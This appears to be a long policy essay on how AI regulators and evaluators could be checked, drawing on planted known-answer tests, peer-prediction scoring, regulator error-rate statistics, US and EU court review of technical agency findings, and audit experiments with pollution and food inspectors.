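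The scheme also avoids an endless chain of monitors. Robinson might take a shortcut, such as glancing at Friday's shoes, instead of checking honestly. If the shortcut's reports would ever differ from those of honest checking, the owner can arrange a case that exposes it. A shortcut that would always give the same reports as honest checking, whatever Friday did, is just as good, so nobody needs to prevent it.

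Rahman points out that neither Robinson nor Friday could take over as owner. If Robinson did, he would have to pay Friday's wages himself, so he would gain nothing by confirming that Friday had worked. Friday, as owner, would be setting the trick questions about himself. For AI, this means neither the agency nor the developer should run the tests that check the agency.

Such tests already exist elsewhere. Rahman lists airport security staff in the United States, who are tested with images of bombs superimposed on their screens and by people who try to smuggle weapons past them. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small tasks, workers who judge the quality of images occasionally get one whose quality is already known. An auditor could give an AI regulator a similar test by submitting a model that the auditor had already confirmed to have a dangerous ability, or a set of safeguards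 with a known flaw.

The main weakness is leaks. If Friday tells Robinson what the owner said, both can stop working and still get paid. Strulovici adds that the owner and Friday could collude against Robinson. Ann knows the right answer every night, provided that nobody else steals from the till, whereas an AI auditor knows it only for the planted cases. These cases must therefore include safe models as well as dangerous ones, or the agency could get a perfect score by flagging every model.

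### Comparing reports when the truth never comes out

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a method called peer prediction for cases with no known answers. Several raters each form a private impression of the same product. A centre collects their reports but never learns the product's true quality. It pays each rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's report.

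Paying raters simply for agreeing would not work. To adapt the paper's numbers, suppose that two laboratories test a model's safeguards, which are equally likely to be strong or weak. Each laboratory's test gives a pass 85% of the time if the safeguards are strong and 45% if they are weak. A laboratory whose test fails should suspect that the safeguards are weak, but it still expects the other laboratory to get a pass with probability 0.54. If it is paid for agreeing, it will therefore report a pass.

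In peer prediction, the centre turns each report into a forecast. After a reported pass, it gives the other laboratory a 71% chance of reporting a pass, and after a reported fail, 54%. It then scores the forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever the other laboratory reported. A laboratory whose test failed, and which expects the other to be honest, can compare its two options:

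- Reporting the fail scores 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69 on average.
- Reporting a pass scores 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75 on average.

Honesty earns the better score, which is the one closer to zero. The centre can add a constant to make the payments positive and multiply them to cover the cost of a proper test.

The result depends on each laboratory expecting the other to be honest. If both always report a pass, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, whereas two honest laboratories average −0.63. If only one switched to "fail", it would score −0.62, so neither gains by switching. Always reporting a pass is therefore also an equilibrium, and it scores higher than honest reporting and requires no testing.

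To guard against collusion, Miller and colleagues suggested choosing the comparison rater at random after the reports are in, and calling in an outside expert when the pattern of reports looks suspicious. Random choice does not help if every laboratory passes everything. They also showed how to make the payments add up to zero, so that raters cannot all earn more by colluding, but laboratories would still save money by skipping the tests.

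People do find these equilibria. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the first experiment on peer prediction, which Gao and colleagues ran in 2014 with workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers could see what each combination of reports would pay, and they quickly coordinated on false reports that paid more. People with no financial reason to be truthful gave more truthful answers. The workers had many rounds to learn to coordinate, as would a few testing institutes that assess one model after another.

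Later designs reduce the problem. In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016), Kong and Schoenebeck built one in which honesty pays more than most forms of coordinated lying. But they also proved that, across a large class of designs, honesty can never pay more than certain schemes in which everyone swaps the labels, calling every pass a fail and every fail a pass. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) describes a stronger guarantee, under which honest reporting is a rater's best strategy whatever the others do. Even this guarantee cannot make careful testing worthwhile if all the other raters file the same report regardless of what they find, because a rater's payment then does not depend on the truth.

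*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares two ways of paying assessors. One uses only occasional checks against the truth, and the other combines such checks with peer prediction, which pays assessors according to how their reports compare with their peers' reports. The paper proves that, for a broad class of designs, adding peer prediction increases the number of checks needed. Assessors paid by comparison with their peers have a reason to keep shirking when everyone else does, and the checks must be frequent enough to overcome it.

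### Estimating a regulator's error rates

Known-answer tests also measure accuracy, whether or not anyone's pay depends on them. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous by some stated standard, and that a regulator flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
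| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the same answers as the table:

P(dangerous | flagged) = (0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 64%

P(dangerous | passed) = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.875 ≈ 2.3%

The regulator flags only one safe model in twenty, but there are nine times as many safe models as dangerous ones, so more than a third of the flags are false alarms. If only 1% of models were dangerous, only 14% of flagged models would be. A developer contesting a flag could fairly ask what share of models the regulator thinks are dangerous, as well as how accurate its tests are.

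In practice nobody would know the 80% in advance, but an auditor could estimate it by planting 20 dangerous models among the regulator's ordinary cases. If the regulator misses three, the estimated miss rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 38%. A regulator with a true miss rate of 38% would have only a 2.5% chance of missing three or fewer of the 20, and one with a true miss rate of 3% would have only a 2.5% chance of missing three or more. The interval includes the true 20%, but it is too wide to distinguish an excellent regulator from a poor one.

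This uncertainty matters much more for passed models than for flagged ones. If the other figures stay the same, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous falls from 68% at the low end of the interval to 58% at the high end, while the chance that a passed model is dangerous rises more than tenfold, from about 0.4% to 4.2%. Even with a perfect score on 20 planted models, the interval for the miss rate would extend up to 17%. With 200 planted models and 30 misses, it would narrow to about 10% to 21%.

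Known-answer tests can also help estimate how many models are dangerous. The share that the regulator flags is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms, and rearranging gives:

share dangerous = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 10%. The share flagged (0.125) comes from the regulator's own records, and the other two figures come from planted safe and dangerous models.

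### Where the models fit AI poorly

An airport screener sees thousands of bags, but an AI agency may evaluate only a few dozen models. If an agency flagged 5 models out of 40, roughly the number CAISI had evaluated by May 2026, its long-run flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 27%. That range includes the 5% false-alarm rate in the example, so the agency's record would be consistent with none of the models being dangerous. Adding 20 planted models would increase its workload by half. An auditor could instead plant something smaller, such as a doctored test log or a single broken safeguard, but this would test only one step of the agency's work.

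The right answer to a planted case may also be disputed. A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, so the cases known to be safe would mostly be old or weak models, which are easy to judge correctly. Planted cases cannot test risk estimates, because those have no confirmed answer.

Peer prediction works without a known correct answer, but it needs a record of past ratings. The centre must know how common strong safeguards are and how often tests pass them, and Miller and colleagues would estimate both from that record. No such record exists for a new kind of model. Miller and colleagues also warn that a rater with extra information about what the next rater will say may skew the report towards it. A testing institute that knows its partner agency's habits has this kind of information.

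Tirole argued that repeated dealings make secret understandings easier, and the same few developers and agencies deal with each other over every major release. His remedy of rotating supervisors is hard to apply when so few people can do the work. Repetition does let an auditor combine the results of known-answer tests over several years, although a change in the agency's staff or methods would make the older results less relevant.

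The hardest problem may be that evaluators recognise the planted cases. They normally know which developer sent a model and roughly what to expect from it, so an unfamiliar one would make them suspicious. Suppose an agency recognises half of the planted dangerous models and flags all of those, but misses 30% of the rest. Its measured miss rate would be 15%, half the rate on real cases, and planting more models would not correct the error. A back-check avoids this because a second team re-measures a real case after the first has reported, as happened in a trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. But the second team needs access to the same model, and its answer may be wrong too.

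All these models treat bad reports as a problem of motive. Bob can count the till if he wants to, but an evaluator may work hard and honestly and still fail to bring out an ability that the AI model has. Better pay will not fix this failure, although a known-answer test could reveal it. Rahman's scheme also assumes that the person in charge wants the truth. A minister looking for a pretext to punish a company has no reason to arrange such tests or publish the results, so someone the minister cannot dismiss would need the power to do both.

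## How courts review technical judgements they could not make themselves

Judges have been checking expert agencies for decades, though few judges have any scientific training. US courts defer by default, which means they accept an agency's judgement unless it is clearly unreasonable. The disagreement has been over how much of the science a judge must understand before deferring.

### Leaded petrol

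In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told refiners to cut the lead in petrol to an average of half a gram per gallon over five years. The Clean Air Act let the agency act against any additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health", and the agency had judged that lead from exhausts posed a significant risk of harm, especially to city children. Refiners and makers of lead additives sued. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies, decided their case, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, in 1976.

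The record ran to more than 10,000 pages, but no single study could settle the matter, because lead from exhausts mixes in the blood with lead from food and old paint. In one experiment, volunteer prisoners spent 18 weeks in a chamber with about twice as much lead in the air as the most polluted cities. Their average blood lead rose from about 20 micrograms per 100 grams to 37, while the average in a control group on the same diet barely changed. Another study found an average of 23.1 micrograms in women living 3.7 metres from a busy road and 17.4 in women living 38 metres away. The companies cited a study of London taxi drivers that found no difference in blood lead between the day and night shifts, but its researchers had never measured the lead in the air the drivers breathed.

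In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit struck down the agency's rules by two votes to one. The full court of nine reheard the case and upheld the rules by five to four. Judge Skelly Wright, for the majority, wrote that the judges had to study the evidence closely enough to see what the agency had relied on and what it had discarded, and then ask only whether its decision had a rational basis. He added that they might well have upheld a decision *not* to regulate on the same record. A court that upholds a finding under this test has therefore ruled only that a reasonable official could have reached it.

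Later research supported the EPA's finding. The agency had treated a blood lead level of 40 micrograms as the warning level, which the companies thought too cautious. US health authorities now follow up children whose level reaches 3.5. Four of the nine judges would have thrown out the EPA's finding, though they had only the evidence available in 1973.

Two judges in the majority argued in this case about what courts should do. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was dangerously unreliable, because they would reach plausible but simplistic views about how much weight each study deserved. He wanted courts to insist on a process that exposed the agency's reasoning to scientists and the public. The EPA had left the judges to work out which procedural steps it had followed. Bazelon thought an agency should organise its evidence and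 show when each piece came in and when outsiders could comment on it.

Judge Harold Leventhal summarised his reply as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." He argued that Congress had given agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would check that agencies used them rationally. Judges already learned enough about technology to decide patent cases, he said, and could do the same when reviewing agencies. In his view, a judge who refused to look at an agency's reasoning couldn't tell whether a challenge to it had any substance.

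Bazelon wanted courts to review an agency's process, while Leventhal wanted a limited review of substance as well. Suppose an AI agency reported, based on 20 attempts in an afternoon, that a model could not write working malware. A judge following Leventhal's approach would ask whether those attempts could support the claim, and would not need a computer science degree to do so.

Some of the arguments in *Ethyl* were of this manageable kind. The companies objected that the prisoners' blood lead had never passed 40 micrograms, and the majority answered that the experiment lasted 18 weeks, while the agency was worried about exposure over a lifetime. Other arguments, such as how far to trust surveys that had not controlled for diet, were much harder for a lay judge to assess. The narrow vote fits Bazelon's worry about such arguments.

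Judge Malcolm Wilkey's dissent also raised an accusation of pretext. It quoted a letter to the EPA from Merlin DuVal, a senior federal health official, who wrote that the agency had made its decision "on grounds other than those having to do with hazard to the public health". DuVal added that EPA staff now wanted to explore whether they could invoke a health hazard to bring the date forward. Every other department asked to comment on the first proposal had also criticised it. The majority still upheld the rules, because its test required only a rational basis in the evidence.

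### What the Supreme Court lets judges ask

Two years later the Supreme Court ruled out much of Bazelon's approach. The Atomic Energy Commission had judged that reprocessing and storing nuclear fuel waste would have relatively insignificant effects on the environment, and had put figures for them in a table for use in licensing power stations. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had objected that it was not allowed to cross-examine anyone at the hearing. The D.C. Circuit had agreed that the procedures were inadequate and had thrown out the part of the rule on waste.

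In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower court. It held that courts can enforce the procedures that a statute or the Constitution requires, but except in extremely rare circumstances they can't add others that they think would work better. If they could, the Court reasoned, agencies would never know what a court might demand and would protect themselves by holding something like a full trial every time. The Court also reasoned that extra procedure would not automatically produce a better record.

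Bazelon's programme therefore has to come from legislators. If an American statute on AI testing does not entitle a developer to see the test logs or question the testers, a court is unlikely to create either right unless the Constitution requires it.

The nuclear table was back before the justices five years later. One of its entries assumed that a sealed underground repository would release no long-lived waste at all. The Commission, by then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, admitted that water might get in, but thought the probabilities favoured success. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it again, and the justices reversed again, by eight votes to none, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). They gave three reasons:

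- The Commission had made the assumption for a limited purpose and was not using it to choose a site or a method of disposal.
- Other entries in the table erred on the side of caution. One assumed that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before anyone sealed the repository.
- The Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

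The third reason, the agency's technical expertise, is the one people remember. *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* (Adler, 2021) describes deference as arguably at its peak when agencies deal with scientific and highly technical matters within their expertise. But the dispute in *Baltimore Gas* was narrower than that description suggests. Nobody seriously disputed that the repository would probably work. The parties disagreed over whether the Commission could keep the remaining uncertainty out of individual licensing decisions. It also helped the Commission's case that it had told the public what might go wrong, including earthquakes, meteor strikes and people digging into the site. An agency that claimed the same deference for a score on a classified AI benchmark would not have made a comparable disclosure.

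Eighteen days after *Baltimore Gas*, the same court ruled against an agency in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It dropped the requirement in 1981 because it concluded that manufacturers would mostly fit automatic belts that people could detach and leave detached. The justices asked whether the agency had examined the relevant data and explained how the facts it found supported its choice, and they held that it had not. The agency had never considered requiring airbags, which would have addressed the problem with detachable belts.

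The justices could see that the agency had skipped a step without knowing how many lives an airbag saves. *State Farm* is the more useful precedent for anyone contesting a finding about AI, because it is easy to imagine an agency making a similar omission. It might test a model with the safeguards switched off and find it too dangerous to release, without considering whether the safeguards would be effective in the released product.

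For forty years, courts also deferred to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes, under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* ruling. Caputo (2026) recounts in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, had told his colleagues, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about whether federal fisheries officials could read a statute as letting them charge herring boats for the observers the boats had to carry. The justices held that judges must work out the best reading of a statute for themselves, but noted that the law still requires deferential review of an agency's fact-finding.

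The two kinds of question are often hard to separate. In *Ethyl*, the majority deferred heavily to the EPA's view that "will endanger" meant a significant risk of harm. The companies said it meant proof of actual harm, which the EPA did not have. A court today would choose between those readings itself, and if it chose the companies' reading, the same blood tests would no longer be enough. A developer that cannot win on the science may therefore do better to challenge the definition of "dangerous".

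*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) confirmed that courts still defer to agencies on technical matters. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The D.C. Circuit faulted the board's environmental report of more than 3,600 pages for including too little about the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent and told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about how far to trace a project's effects and in how much detail. The ruling concerns one environmental statute, so it may not carry over to AI. If it did, an agency assessing a model could decide for itself whether to also consider what people might build with it.

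### European courts and the quality of evidence

Courts in the European Union ask more pointed questions. The leading case is about packaging. The European Commission had blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, the world leader in drinks cartons, and Sidel, the leading French maker of equipment for plastic bottles, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission loses appeal for annulment of Court of First Instance ruling* (2005). It predicted that the merged company would use its hold over carton customers to dominate the market for bottling machines by 2005. A lower EU court annulled the veto and the higher court agreed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005) accepted that the Commission has some discretion in economic matters, but held that judges must still ask:

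1. Is the evidence accurate, reliable and consistent?
2. Does it include all the information needed to assess a complex situation?
3. Can it support the conclusions drawn from it?

The judges thought these questions mattered even more when the Commission was making a prediction. The chains of cause and effect in this kind of merger are "dimly discernible", so the quality of the evidence is particularly important. In *Baltimore Gas*, by contrast, the justices treated the difficulty of prediction as a reason for leniency. The difference may partly reflect the stakes, which were a ban on a company's deal in one case and a planning assumption in the other. Still, an official estimate of how much a model raises the risk of a biological attack is a prediction with long chains of cause and effect. Under the American approach, courts would defer to it most where the evidence is thinnest, which is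 where the European approach would have them examine it most closely.

Courts can take that closer look without requiring certainty. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. Its producer, Pfizer, sued. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the company alleged errors in assessing and managing the risk, among other faults, and the court rejected every claim in 2002. *Pfizer Animal Health* came three years before *Tetra Laval* set out its test, but the judges also examined how the evidence had been put together. They required a scientific risk assessment before any ban, from experts whose advice rested on "excellence, independence and transparency", in words quoted by *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case.

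The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate danger in the antibiotic. The court held that the politicians could depart from its advice only if they gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard. An AI Office that overruled its technical advisers could expect courts to require something similar.

European judges sometimes find an error in the science. One case concerned titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, medicines and toys. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025) traces the dispute to 2016, when a French agency sent a proposal to the European Chemicals Agency. The EU later classified certain powders as suspected carcinogens when inhaled. The decision depended largely on a rat study, and on whether the rats' lungs had been so overloaded that any dust might have caused tumours.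 The European agency's expert committee calculated the load from the density of single particles, but the particles clump together, and the clumps are less dense and take up more room in the lung. In 2022 a lower court annulled the classification because the committee had made a manifest error in assessing the study by overlooking this.

France and the Commission appealed and lost in August 2025. European Coatings reported that the higher court thought the lower one had exceeded the limits of its review in places, but agreed that the committee had not taken every relevant factor into account. The legal scholar Antoine Bailleux argues that the higher court's conceptual distinctions show that it is reluctant to review such errors seriously. It is safer for a judge to criticise a regulator for leaving something out than for getting the physics wrong, even when, as here, the two criticisms amount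 to much the same thing.

The ruling took effect immediately and the labelling duties ended, according to eco-INSTITUT (2025). This was almost three years after the first court found the error, a long time compared with the lifespan of an AI model.

### When the evidence is secret

All these courts could read the agency's file. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four small wind farm projects in Oregon. One site was inside airspace that the US Navy restricts for training, and the others were within seven miles of it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of departments that screens foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building. President Obama then ordered it to sell. Nobody told Ralls what the threat was or showed it any evidence, and the statute bars courts from reviewing the president's findings.

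Ralls could still complain about the procedure, because the Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law. The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) held that, before such an order takes effect, the government must:

- tell the affected party what it proposes to do
- give it the unclassified evidence behind the decision
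- let it rebut that evidence

The government was allowed to withhold classified evidence. It argued that Ralls had already been heard, because the company had filed a 25-page notice, answered questions and given a presentation. The judges replied that Ralls could not address concerns nobody had described to it. They did not know whether a better procedure would have changed the president's mind, but they did not think this mattered.

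After the ruling, the government handed over a large amount of unclassified evidence and claimed executive privilege over parts of only two documents, according to Mondaq's *US government produces unclassified documents in litigation regarding CFIUS review of Chinese*. Much of what Ralls had not been allowed to see was therefore not secret. The same may be true of the files behind findings about AI models, which can include ordinary test logs and correspondence with the developer as well as a classified benchmark.

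But *Ralls* gives a company no way to show that the finding was wrong. If the decisive evidence is classified, the company can rebut only the rest. The decision also did not help the company, Ralls, show that the finding was a pretext. Ralls said that there were dozens, if not hundreds, of foreign-made and foreign-owned turbines in or near the same airspace, and the government conceded that there were others nearby. Such a comparison might expose a pretext, but the trial judge had ruled that the statute barred the claim of unequal treatment.

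The right also depends on having property to lose. Ralls had already completed its purchase and had about $6 million at stake. A developer forbidden to sell its own model would have a similar argument, but one that lost customers after an official warning might not, because the government would not have taken any of the developer's property.

British law partly addresses the problem of secret evidence. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a court can hear sensitive evidence in a civil case without one of the parties present, while a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate argues on that party's behalf. Once the advocate has seen the secret material, the advocate and the party can hardly communicate about the case. This would be a serious handicap in a dispute over an AI evaluation, because the developer's own engineers would probably be the people best able to spot a flaw in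 the test.

American courts will rule on an official action after it has expired if it was too short to litigate fully and the same party can reasonably expect to face another. As a rule of thumb, they treat less than two years as too short. The committee's order against Ralls lasted only 57 days before the president's order replaced it. The trial judge dismissed that part of the case as moot, but the D.C. Circuit revived it. A developer that releases several models a year could make the same argument about the 30 days of early government access under Executive Order 14409, if it could find a law to sue under, but a win would only help with its next model.

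### How often agencies lose

*What Do the Studies of Judicial Review of Agency Actions Mean?* (Richard Pierce, 2011) reviewed the available counts and found that US courts uphold agencies in about 70% of cases. The rate varied little with the legal test judges said they were applying, and politics had more effect. *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein, 2008) examined appeals against decisions by the EPA and the national labour board. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were far more likely to strike down a conservative decision as arbitrary than a liberal one, and Republican appointees did the reverse. These counts cover many kinds of agency decision, so the rate for purely scientific findings could be higher or lower.

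The other 30% may differ greatly from the agencies' error rate, because companies choose which findings to challenge. Suppose that an agency makes 1,000 findings, of which 50 are unreasonable, and that companies sue over the 100 that look weakest. If 30 of those are unreasonable, a perfect court would overturn 30% of the cases before it, although only 5% of the agency's findings were unreasonable. The other 20 unreasonable findings would never reach the court. Agencies also drop findings they don't expect to be able to defend in court, and nobody counts those. And a loss often means only that the agency explained itself badly, in which case it can reach the same conclusion again with better reasons.

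The mix of cases here also depends on who can sue. Companies brought *Ethyl*, *Pfizer*, *Ralls* and the titanium dioxide case to challenge findings that something was dangerous. In the two nuclear cases, an environmental group argued that the regulator had understated a danger. It could sue because federal law requires agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major decisions and lets outsiders enforce that duty in court. NRDC had also sued to make the EPA reach a decision on leaded petrol, and won an order giving the agency 30 days to do so. Executive Order 14409 provides no similar way to sue for people who think the government has wrongly cleared an AI model.

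### The scrutable state

Caputo offers an explanation for why judges came to check agencies' procedures. Governments need expert agencies to deal with complicated technology, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for courts, Congress and the public to follow what it does. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap" and traces it to the railway commission that Congress set up in 1887. Judges could not assess whether a freight rate was fair, so they checked whether the commission had held a hearing and kept a record. Each new generation of technology brought more procedures, which themselves became a burden. A recent revision of one air pollution standard changed a single number, but it took three years and the agency had to process 700,000 comments.

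On this account, the Supreme Court's recent rulings are attempts to make government "scrutable", so that outsiders can understand a decision and see who is responsible for it. *Loper Bright* moves legal questions to judges. *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, so that voters know whom to blame. *Seven County* fits because deference in that case simplified a procedure. Caputo agrees with the court about the problem but thinks its solution deprives government of expertise just when it needs more.

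*Slaughter* complicates checks on the AI regulator, because Congress can no longer assign them to a commission whose heads the president cannot dismiss.

Caputo's own proposals are for agencies that *use* AI. Federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses in their latest inventory. An agency would keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, how it was tested and monitored, and which version was in use. A sufficiently important change to the system would count as a change to the rule it applies, and would need fresh procedure. Courts would then practise "deference to audit", trusting an agency because it had audited its systems to a set standard rather than because of its expertise.

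The dossier would also work well for agencies that *judge* AI. For each finding, it would record the model version, whether the safeguards were on, how long the testers tried and what failed. Bazelon asked for something very similar in 1976. An agency can open its own software to a court, but the model it is judging belongs to someone else, and parts of the dossier would have to stay confidential.

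A trigger for material changes also makes sense, because a finding about one version of a model may not be true of the next. But the developer controls the updates and could escape an unwelcome finding by making a trivial change and declaring the old version obsolete. The rule would have to depend on whether the change could plausibly alter the test result, and the agency would need access to the new version to find out.

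Deference to audit is the most attractive of the three and the hardest to transfer. Courts would rely on a measured error rate, perhaps from planted cases, instead of the reputation of an agency such as CAISI. Caputo expects the approach to save work because one audit of a system can support many later decisions. An agency that evaluates few models, with methods that change every few months, would get much less use from each audit. Methods for testing frontier models are also too unsettled to supply the "set standards" that the audit would apply. If courts adopted the idea too early, they might defer to a certificate, much as Power feared.

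Caputo also hopes that AI will help the overseers, by letting a judge ask questions about a long technical record and find the assumptions behind a conclusion. This would answer some of Bazelon's doubts, since a judge with a good AI assistant need not be technically illiterate. In a dispute about an AI developer, though, the assistant would probably run on a model made by that developer or by one of its few competitors. A court could put the same questions to models from several companies and ask an independent human expert to resolve any differences between the answers.

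## Experiments on inspectors and on lay judges of expert disputes

Nobody can work out a regulator's error rate from its losses in court, because companies choose which findings to challenge. A more direct way to measure errors is to have someone else inspect the same thing and compare the results. Researchers and officials have done this with pollution auditors in India, restaurant inspectors in Seattle and nursing-home inspectors across the United States.

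When two inspections produce different findings, the person who has to decide which to believe often couldn't have carried out either one. Other experiments measure how well people choose between experts who know more than they do.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits the plant three times a year, measures the pollution in its waste water and chimneys, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The plant chooses and pays the firm. An auditor can lose its certificate for filing a false report, but hardly anyone checked the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they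 reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's cooperation. Their sample was all 473 plants of the relevant class in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of these for a new system, which worked as follows:

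- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These visits were the back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

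The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the engineers also made surprise visits to some of them, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, while the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

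The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms taking the new jobs. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors still put 39% of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of that difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the board's penalties. The board threatened closure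 or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under half the limit, so only the dirtiest plants had much to fear from an honest report. A more reliable finding about an AI model would also change little if no consequence followed from it.

The trial can't show which part of the new system had the largest effect, because every plant in the system got all the parts. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the parts also reinforce each other. If plants could choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, whatever the back-checks found. Without back-checks, a plant could secretly bribe its randomly assigned auditor. Duflo and colleagues regard back-checks as a good substitute for the arranged violations in Rahman's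 theory of monitoring, because pollution naturally varies enough to test whether an auditor is measuring it.

Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that gives neither the auditors nor the board any say in who audits whom, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

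Random assignment would be hard to copy for AI because it needs many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and only a handful of bodies can test a frontier model. Back-checks would be easier. CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, so repeating 20% of them would have meant about eight repeats. If 29% of the findings were wrong, as with the readings in Gujarat, eight accurate repeats would have a 94% chance of exposing at least one error. If only 5% were wrong, the chance would be 34%. A few back-checks can therefore expose an agency that is often wrong, but they can't show that its error rate is low.

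The trial tested private auditors, not the pollution board. The researchers made the random assignments and raised the money for the fees, so the auditors did not depend on the plants or the board for their pay. To check an AI agency this way, someone outside both the agency and the developers would have to make the assignments and raise the money.

### Food inspectors in the same kitchen

The auditors in Gujarat had a reason to misreport what they found, but a trial in King County, which includes Seattle, showed that inspectors with no such reason also disagree. For *Does Peer Review Work?*, Ho (2017) worked with the county's health department to randomly assign half of its food inspectors to a peer review programme. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading the inspection, scored violations separately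 and then compared scores.

Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, report that pairs of inspectors visiting the same kitchen cited major items of the health code differently in 60% of inspections, even when they agreed about the food risks. In one restaurant, two inspectors watched the staff make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite it. The 60% figure sounds worse than it is, since inspectors check many items on each visit and could differ on just one. They agreed more often about the violations most likely to make people ill.

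AI evaluators could easily disagree in the same way. Two of them might read the same log of a model attacking a practice network and agree on every step the model took, but disagree about whether the attack was "unaided". Repeating the test would not help, because they would be disagreeing about the standard. King County dealt with such disagreements by having inspectors discuss the most confusing items in weekly meetings and then writing guidance on them.

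Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that the two groups carried out independently. Peer review led inspectors to detect 17% to 19% more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so the group also became more consistent. The county has since made peer review routine for all its food inspectors.

The trial had no set of correct answers to compare against, so it couldn't measure accuracy. Inspectors who find more violations may be catching real problems or becoming too strict, and two inspectors who agree may both be wrong. Still, wide disagreement shows that some inspectors are making mistakes. Such disagreement is common in other fields too. Ho cites a study of forty nuclear inspectors in which the least observant detected under 10% of violations and the most observant over 60%. Among New York immigration judges who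 had each heard more than a hundred asylum cases, one granted 6% of claims and another 91%.

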